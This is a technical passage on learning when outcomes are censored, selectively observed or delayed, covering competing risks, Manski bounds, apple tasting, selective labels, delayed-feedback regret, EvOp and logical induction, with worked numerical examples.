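The same calculation works if each insect has its own cut-off time, or if the death rate depends on inputs such as temperature. Given the inputs, the cut-off time must be unrelated to how much longer the insect would have lived. This condition fails if the researcher removes insects that look weak. The estimate also relies on the exponential model's assumption that the death rate is constant, and a five-week study provides no data to test this after week 5.

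### Different models that fit the same data

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, showed what can go wrong when censoring depends on the outcome. He considers animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential time of death from each cause, but researchers see only the earliest of these times and its cause. Censoring has the same structure. Let Y₁ be an insect's lifetime and Y₂ the time at which it would escape from the cage, and suppose that:

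P(Y₁ > t₁ and Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

These figures come from one of Tsiatis's examples. The true mean lifetime is again 10 weeks. Because of the last term, long-lived insects tend to escape early, so those that remain in the cage die faster than the others would have. At week t, the death rate among the remaining insects is 0.1 + 0.02t.

A researcher who assumes that escapes are unrelated to lifetimes will take this as the death rate of all the insects. The share that would survive to week t if none escaped is then estimated as exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which gives a mean lifetime of 5.5 weeks. Even unlimited data would not correct this error. The model with independent escapes exactly reproduces the frequency of every death and every escape, so no test on these data can reject it. Tsiatis proves that such a model always exists, whatever the true dependence, and concludes that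 a good fit does not confirm independence.

Realizability does not help here because the data do not change the odds between the two models, just as they did not for hypotheses that differed only on inputs missing from the source. The mixture bound still holds for forecasts of what the researcher will see in the cage, but it does not limit the error in estimating how long the insects would live if none could escape.

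Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, give further assumptions under which the data determine the answer when inputs are available. Their results cover models in which the inputs scale the death rate and models in which they scale the time to death.

### Bounds that need fewer assumptions

A learner that can't justify such assumptions can still work out which answers the data rule out. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, shows that a limit on the values y can take is enough to bound its average at x. For a yes-or-no outcome:

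P(y=1|x) = P(y=1|x, s=1) P(s=1|x) + P(y=1|x, s=0) P(s=0|x)

The data determine everything on the right except P(y=1|x, s=0), which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the borrower example, 60% of borrowers enter the records and 75% of those repay. The true repayment rate is therefore between 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% and 45% + 40% = 85%, a range that includes the actual value of 50%. The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

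*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with these bounds, since assuming that outcomes are missing at random gives a single answer but may make it less credible. Many intermediate assumptions are possible. For example, if the bank assumes that the missing borrowers repay no more often than the recorded ones, the upper bound falls from 85% to 75%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the corresponding range for the average of a rating from 1 to M. Its width is M − 1 times the missing share, or 1.6 stars for a five-star rating with 40% missing, and no narrower range is valid without further information.

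A wide range may still determine the best prediction. If 80% of borrowers entered the records and 75% of those repaid, the true rate would be between 60% and 80%. "Repays" would be the best prediction under zero-one loss, regardless of how borrowers were selected. With the original figures, the range includes one half, so the best prediction remains unknown.

The same reasoning applies to lifetimes. If no insect lives beyond 50 weeks, the five-week study shows only that the mean lifetime is between 3.9 and 31 weeks, and any more precise estimate depends on the exponential model. In Tsiatis's example, 13.5% of the insects are alive and still in the cage at week 5, and about 55% have escaped. Anywhere from none to all of the escaped insects may have lived to week 5, so the share that would survive that long is between 14% and 68%. This range contains both the true figure of 61% and the 47%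 that follows from assuming independence.

### When the learner's own decisions hide outcomes

Suppose a lender starts with a uniform prior over the repayment rate of a group of applicants, and lends whenever the expected rate is at least one half. The expected rate starts at one half, so the lender makes the first loan. If the true rate is 0.7, this loan defaults with probability 0.3. If it does, the expected rate falls to 1/3 and the lender never lends to the group again. Only loans produce outcomes, so the lender gets no more data that could correct its estimate.

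The lender can stop even after a good start, because it stops as soon as defaults outnumber repayments. Counting from the first loan, the probability that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If the true repayment rate is 0.3 instead, the lender is certain to stop, after 2.5 loans on average. Its feedback therefore corrects an estimate that is too optimistic but not one that is too pessimistic.

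Each forecast is still optimal under the lender's prior. The lender decides using only outcomes it has already seen, so the missing outcomes satisfy Rubin's conditions and the posterior is correct. Among groups drawn from the uniform prior whose first loan defaults, the average repayment rate is 1/3, and three quarters have a rate below one half. This lender's group is in the remaining quarter, with a rate above one half. The forecast of 1/3 has an expected excess log loss of 0.28 nats for every later applicant, so the total grows without limit. The mixture bound does not apply to these applicants because the lender never sees their outcomes.

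The decision to stop is optimal only if the lender considers each loan by itself. Suppose that a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 1 unit. After the first default, 100 trial loans would lose 33 units on average. But if 10,000 more applicants follow, knowing the group's repayment rate is worth about 833 units on average, because the lender could then lend to the group if its rate is above one half. A lender with the same prior who plans ahead will therefore make some trial loans. Lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse also gives each of them a known chance of entering the records, so the lender can weight their outcomes correctly.

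### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call learning from this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". A learner inspects apples one at a time and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. It makes a mistake when it tastes a rotten apple or throws away a good one. Similarly, a lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan.

The number of mistakes that missing outcomes cause depends on which outcome is rare. Suppose there are infinitely many types of applicant and exactly one type defaults. The lender can lend to everyone until a default reveals the type, so it makes only one mistake. If exactly one type repays, a lender who saw every outcome would again make only one mistake, by refusing everyone until the first repayment. A lender who sees the outcomes only of its own loans cannot do this, because it learns nothing from the applicants it refuses.

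If this lender makes trial loans at random, with probability q for each of T applicants, then on average it makes at most qT bad loans, and it refuses fewer than 1/q good applicants before finding the type that repays. With q = 1/√T, the expected total is at most 2√T mistakes, or 200 for 10,000 applicants. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) cites a general version of this bound from earlier work by Helmbold and co-authors. If a learner with full feedback makes at most M₊ mistakes by wrongly predicting 1 and M₋ by wrongly predicting 0, then a learner with apple-tasting feedback can keep its expected mistakes to at most M₊ + 2√(T M₋).

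Raman and colleagues prove that in the realizable case, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over T rounds stays constant, grows like √T, or grows like T, depending on the class. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow like T. Every finite class has a constant limit on mistakes, but that limit can be large. For example, if only one of 2²⁰ types of borrower repays, trying each type once can produce more than a million bad loans.

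When outcomes are noisy, the learner makes at most 3√(L T log T) more mistakes than the best hypothesis in the class, where T is the number of rounds and L is the number of mistakes an opponent can force in the realizable case with full feedback. For the 2²⁰ evenly spaced thresholds discussed earlier, L is 20, so the bound over a million rounds is about 50,000 extra mistakes, or 5% of the rounds.

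A learner can do better by choosing which of n inputs to predict next, as in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026). In the realizable case, this adds a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than log n. For some classes the number still grows roughly like √n, and for others like n.

### Retraining and testing on selected cases

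In machine learning, outcomes that depend on earlier decisions are called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail decisions, in which detaining a defendant hides whether they would have committed a crime or missed the court date if released. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden, such as an untested patient's disease, from outcomes that never occur, such as the repayment of a loan that nobody made.

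A lender that retrains its model only on accepted applicants can make the model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant repays. The input x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model's repayment probability is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and a limit, here 3, and the lender accepts anyone whose score θx is at least zero. If the lender observed every applicant's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 50%. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining moves θ to 3, which lowers the predicted repayment probability for the other 90% of applicants to 5%. The model's average log loss over all applicants is then 2.75, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

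The lender in this example selects by input alone, so p(y|x) in its records is correct. The harm arises because the model is misspecified and cannot give both kinds of applicant a high probability. A model with a separate probability for each input would be right about the accepted applicants, but the records would still contain nothing about the rejected applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy based on bounds like Manski's. The lender uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, it uses an upper limit on the expected loss, calculated from a range assumed to contain the true repayment probability. They prove a limit on how far the parameters after one round of this retraining can be from those that the full set of outcomes would give. For a logistic model, this limit is proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average width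 of their ranges. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. The guarantee requires that the ranges contain the true probabilities, which the lender cannot establish from the records of accepted applicants without further assumptions.

Selection can also distort the evaluation of a model that is already in use. Suppose a rule flags 60 of 100 sick patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones. Doctors give a definitive test to everyone flagged and to a random 10% of the others. The tested patients include 64 sick people, of whom the rule flagged 60, and 171 healthy people, of whom it flagged 90. The rule appears to detect 94% of the sick and clear 47% of the healthy, but the true figures are 60% and 90%. This happens even though the doctors select patients by input alone, because these measures depend on p(x|y), which covariate shift does not preserve.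 Giving each tested but unflagged patient a weight of ten restores the correct figures.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, notes that medical researchers have long studied this problem as "verification bias". In practice, the decision to test also depends on a doctor's judgement, and simple weights may then fail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who may know more than the records contain. It gives bounds for that case, and obtains exact values only if outcomes are missing at random given the inputs and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

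Doctors sometimes cannot explore, because that would mean giving or withholding treatment just to see what happens. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. It evaluates models by the usual measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and by experts' guesses about what would have happened for the rest. A model that agrees with the experts on the uncertain patients may share their mistakes, and nobody can check those mistakes against a later outcome.

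## Outcomes that arrive late, without limit

A school that forecasts how its eleven-year-olds will do in an exam at sixteen eventually sees every result. But it has to make five more years of forecasts before the first results arrive. The mixture bound does not cover this case, because it assumes that the learner sees each outcome before making its next forecast.

### A fixed delay

Suppose the outcome of round t arrives at the end of round t + d, so that d = 0 is the usual case. The learner can restore the usual conditions by running d + 1 copies of itself in rotation. With d = 9, one copy forecasts in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, another in rounds 2, 12, 22, and so on up to the tenth copy. The outcome of round 1 arrives at the end of round 10, just in time for the first copy's next forecast. Each copy sees its own outcomes without delay, so its total expected excess log loss is at most ln(1/w),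 and the total for all the copies is at most:

(d + 1) ln(1/w)

For w = 2⁻²⁰ and d = 9, this is 139 nats instead of 13.9.

Although the copies do not share data, no method does better in the worst case. In the earlier example, the truth consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, each with prior probability 1/2. If an opponent asks about each fact ten times in a row, the learner must give all ten forecasts before it sees the first outcome, and it loses ln 2 each time. The total loss is 200 ln 2, or about 139 nats.

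Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, proved that this rotation minimises worst-case regret when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and extended the result to log loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best rule in some comparison set, chosen with hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, state the cost in general terms. If a method's regret over n rounds is at most f(n) without delay, the rotation's regret is at most:

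(d + 1) f(n/(d + 1))

With f(n) = √n, n = 10,000 and d = 99, each of the 100 copies has a regret of at most 10, so the total is at most 1,000, compared with 100 without delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) still uses this method, running k copies to handle delays of up to k rounds. Regret in its setting grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, and running 1,000 copies raises that bound tenfold.

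Delay does much less harm when the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner then needs a certain number of outcomes but can use outcomes from any rounds, so a delay of 99 rounds leaves it about 99 rounds behind. Joulani and colleagues prove that, for a learner choosing among finitely many actions, the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, assuming the delays are independent of the outcomes.

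### Delays that grow

If the delay varies, the learner can start a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for outcomes. This takes G + 1 copies, where G is the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. G replaces d in the regret bound, and occasional long delays do little harm. If the delays are independent draws with a mean of 10 rounds, Joulani and colleagues' formula bounds the expected value of G over a million rounds at about 62.

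The average regret per round can still shrink when delays grow without limit, as long as they grow slowly. With f(n) = √n, the bound is √((G + 1)n), so if G grows like √n, the average shrinks like n^(−1/4). But if 90% of all outcomes are outstanding, the bound is about 0.95n, and the average need not shrink. *Online Nonsubmodular Minimization with Delayed Costs* (2022) avoids this problem by assuming that the delay at round t grows more slowly than t raised to some power below 1.

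More recent bounds have the same limit. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound in which the regret added by delay grows like the square root of the sum of all the delays. If each delay is proportional to the round number, the sum over n rounds grows like n², so this term grows like n. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a learner that can track only K pending forecasts. It can track them all if K is at least one more than the longest delay, but no fixed K is enough if the delays keep growing.

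Such delays occur when a learner predicts the results of computations that are too large to run yet. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives the example of a physics simulator. The learner sees where a ball ends up in many small environments and has to predict where it will end up in a large one. Computers eventually run the larger cases, but by then the learner has had to predict many even larger ones.

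### A definition of optimal forecasting

In their model, the world produces an endless sequence of outcomes and a sequence of observations. Each observation reveals finitely many outcomes, possibly none, and some outcomes may never be revealed. Before each outcome, a forecaster receives the observations so far and either gives a forecast or abstains. The theorems cover squared error on probabilities, but not log loss, because log loss gets steeper without bound as the probability approaches zero.

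Garrabrant and colleagues call a forecaster Bayes-optimal if it meets two conditions:

- With probability 1, the observations eventually reveal every outcome it forecasts.
- Each of its forecasts minimises the expected loss under the true distribution, given the observations so far.

Like the Bayes predictor, this forecaster has no prior, but its definition requires someone to see the outcomes, and the Bayes predictor's does not. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin that nobody will ever look at has the right probability, but is not Bayes-optimal in this sense. The paper includes the requirement because its method is based on forecasters' results. This rules out the permanently hidden outcomes of the previous section.

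### Coins that repeat

The paper's counterexample uses fair coins. The forecaster predicts coin 1 once, coin 2 ten times, coin 3 a hundred times, and so on. It learns how coin k landed only after making all 10^(k−1) forecasts about it. After seven coins it has made 1,111,111 forecasts, 90% of them about the seventh coin.

Nothing the forecaster has seen bears on the current coin, so the optimal forecast is always 50%, with a squared error of 0.25 per round. A gambler who always gives heads a probability of 100% loses 0 in each round if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The total losses after seven coins are:

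| Forecaster | Seventh coin lands heads | Seventh coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 277,778 | 277,778 |
| Always heads | At most 111,111 | At least 1,000,000 |
| Always tails | At least 1,000,000 | At most 111,111 |

Whenever a coin lands heads, the heads gambler is ahead of the optimal forecaster after that coin, however badly it did on earlier coins. With fair coins, this happens infinitely often.

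Learning theorists call a forecaster consistent if its expected average regret tends to zero. No forecaster can be consistent here if the comparison set contains both gamblers. Every forecaster has an expected loss of at least 0.25 per round. After each coin, one of the two gamblers has been right in about 90% of the rounds so far, so its average loss is at most 0.1. The expected average regret is therefore at least 0.15 after every coin.

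This is a flaw in regret as a measure, because we choose the winning gambler after the coin has landed. Each gambler has an expected loss of 0.5 per round, twice that of the optimal 50% forecast, so the forecast does much better if we choose the gambler in advance and compare expected losses.

Giving later rounds less weight solves the problem only for this schedule. If round n has weight proportional to 1/n, every coin counts about equally. But if coin k repeats 10^(10^k) times, each coin again has about ten times the weight of the one before. Garrabrant and colleagues reject tailoring the weights to each environment and compare doing so to building in the optimal forecaster from the start.

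### Comparing forecasters on a few rounds

Their own algorithm, EvOp, receives a list of forecasters, or experts, and decides which one to copy. It compares two experts as follows:

1. Find a round in which their forecasts differ by more than 1/m.
2. Wait for the outcome of that round, ignoring all rounds in between.
3. Add the difference between their losses to a running score, then look for the next disagreement.

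The score of expert i against expert j is:

Σ [loss of i − loss of j − ρε/(2m²)]

where the sum is over the compared rounds, ρ measures how strongly the loss function curves (2 for squared error), and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. Low scores are good. The last term gives expert i a small advantage in each comparison, so a challenger that takes longer to prove itself has to prove more. EvOp then adds i − j − m, finds each expert's worst score over all j and m, and copies the expert whose worst score is lowest. Experts far down the list therefore start at a disadvantage.

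In the coin example, EvOp compares the heads gambler with the 50% forecaster once per coin. The gambler does better by 0.25 on heads and worse by 0.75 on tails, so it falls behind by 0.25 per coin on average. After 100 coins its expected deficit is 25, with a standard deviation of 5, so one lucky coin can no longer make up for it.

By the main theorem, if an expert on the list is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence of the outcomes, the difference between that expert's loss and EvOp's on the subsequence tends to zero with probability 1. The optimal expert's worst score stays bounded, because no challenger can keep beating it when each comparison begins after the previous outcome has arrived. The worst score of any expert that keeps disagreeing with it by a fixed amount grows without limit. So on the subsequence, EvOp eventually copies only experts whose forecasts approach the optimal ones.

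The theorem requires a fairly modest form of realizability. For example, if an expert is optimal on every second outcome and abstains on the rest, EvOp will learn to match it where it forecasts. But the theorem gives no guarantee on a subsequence where the best expert is good but not optimal.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound for finitely many experts who all forecast every outcome and keep disagreeing. If the outcome of round n arrives by round g(n), and two experts disagree again by round h(n), each new comparison can require applying g and h again. In the coin example, 100 comparisons take about 10⁹⁹ rounds. If g(n) = 2ⁿ, five applications starting from round 1 lead to round 2^65,536. Garrabrant and colleagues say that even "weak" is too kind a word for these bounds, and they describe EvOp as a first step rather than a practical algorithm.

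### Does Bayesian updating fail too?

The coins might seem to show that a Bayesian learner cannot cope with unlimited delays either. Whether it can depends on how its likelihood treats the repeats. Suppose the learner considers three hypotheses, under which every coin has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of landing heads, and gives them equal prior weight. The coins land heads and tails alternately, starting with heads. The table shows the leading hypothesis and its odds against the runner-up:

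| Coins so far | If each round counts as a separate toss | If each coin counts as one toss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (4 heads, 3 tails) | 90%, by about 10^187,000 to 1 | 50%, by 12 to 1 |
| 8 (4 heads, 4 tails) | 10%, by about 10^1,870,000 to 1 | 50%, by 60 to 1 |

A learner that treats every round as a separate toss behaves much like the gamblers. It assigns a probability near 1 to the coins favouring heads, and one coin later it assigns a probability near 1 to their favouring tails. Its likelihood is misspecified, because the 1,111,111 outcomes come from only seven tosses. The correct joint likelihood is the product of only seven probabilities. A learner that uses it gives the eighth coin a 52.7% chance of heads, which is close to the optimal 50%.

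As the number of coins grows, this learner's forecasts approach 50% and its average excess loss over the optimal forecaster tends to zero. No learner's average regret against the two gamblers tends to zero, including this one's. Conditioning on the evidence works here, but regret is a bad measure of how well it works.

The delay removes the mixture bound on the learner's total loss. If each coin counts once, the total expected excess is still at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. But the learner has to repeat the forecast of 52.7% ten million times before it sees how the eighth coin landed, and each round adds 0.0015 nats of expected excess, for a total of about 15,000 nats on that one coin.

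EvOp has the advantage of not requiring information about which rounds share a coin, only about when outcomes arrive. The Bayesian learner needs a hypothesis that describes the repeats. The drawback is that EvOp discards data. If every round were a separate toss and the results arrived on the same schedule, a Bayesian learner with the right likelihood could use all 1,111,111 results, while EvOp would still make only about seven comparisons between experts who always disagree.

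### When silence is evidence

In the coin example, the delay is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the delay depends on the outcome, the learner can learn something from not having heard yet. Suppose that 20% of people who see an advertisement buy the product, that 60% of those buyers do so within a week, and that nobody announces a decision not to buy. After a week without a purchase, the chance that a person will still buy is:

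0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9.1%

A learner that counts only reports will conclude that everyone buys. One that treats a week's silence as a refusal will estimate 12%. The correct likelihood uses the probability of silence for each silent person, just as the insect study used the probability of living to week 5 for each survivor. This gives the right figure of 20%, but only if the learner knows that 60% of buyers act within a week. Without that knowledge, the same data also fit a product that 12% of people buy at once. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a reward that is certain but never arrives looks the same as no reward.

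Delays of this kind can also reverse a comparison. Suppose treatment A helps 60% of patients and treatment B helps 50%. Half of A's successes and half of B's failures appear late, and all other results appear early. Among the early results, A succeeds in 0.3/0.7 = 43% of cases and B in 0.5/0.75 = 67%, so B looks much better than A even though it helps fewer patients.

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, calculate how long a learner has to wait in such problems. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. If the delays are independent of the rewards, the added regret is roughly the median delay, even if some rewards never arrive. If the delays depend on the rewards, the added regret is roughly the time by which a share 1 − Δ/4 of the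 rewards has arrived, where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best action and the next best. With a gap of 10 percentage points, that share is 97.5%. The learner must wait this long because the missing rewards could all be high or all be low. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound.

Han (2026) refines this result in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*. The required share becomes 1 − cΔ for any c below 1, and the regret added by delay depends only on the worse actions, so the best action's rewards need not arrive. At c = 1, the missing share can equal the gap Δ, and the worst-case regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

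In some medical problems the delay is itself the outcome, as when a doctor wants to know how long a patient will survive. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) extends the study of such delays to learners that also receive inputs. Other delays are unrelated to the outcomes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its method for monitoring a predictor's misses keeps its guarantee under these unrelated delays if the misses are also independent of one another.

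### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) applies the idea of waiting for feedback to mathematics, where outcomes arrive late because proofs take time. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises it each day, while a slower process adds to a list of proven sentences. The probabilities act as prices for shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any polynomial-time trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computable method can meet this condition.

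Long delays do not stop a logical inductor from learning a pattern. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems whose proofs take far longer to find. The inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n then tends to 1, however late the proof arrives. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy again. Like EvOp, this trader waits for the last outcome to arrive before moving on to the next case. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes such inductors as outpacing the process that supplies their proofs.

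The repeated coins also have a mathematical counterpart. The paper constructs groups of sentences, with sizes 1, 10, 100 and so on. Every sentence in a group states that the same very distant digit of π is even, and each group uses a different digit. Someone who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the seventh group's digit is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111,111 sentences are true, and these reasonable forecasts look badly calibrated.

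For such sequences, the paper proves only that the inductor's average bias keeps returning close to zero. But the bias converges to zero on any subsequence in which a fast program can work out each outcome before the inductor has to forecast the next. A related theorem uses tests that put only a limited total weight on the forecasts made while an outcome is pending. If the share of true sentences tends to 50% on every such test, the inductor's probabilities also tend to 50%. Its probabilities for the repeated digits therefore tend to 50%, assuming that no efficient method can predict those digits.

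This partly fills a gap in the work on EvOp, which lacked a satisfactory definition of a sequence that looks random to a reasoner with limited computing power. A logical inductor also does not need a list containing an optimal expert. But its guarantees, too, are about the limit, and the paper warns that convergence may take a very long time.

Researchers in ordinary online learning have since begun to study calibration under delay. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to convert any method with low regret under delayed outcomes into one whose forecasts are calibrated across many overlapping groups of cases. The conversion cannot help in the coin example, because no forecaster there has low regret against both gamblers.
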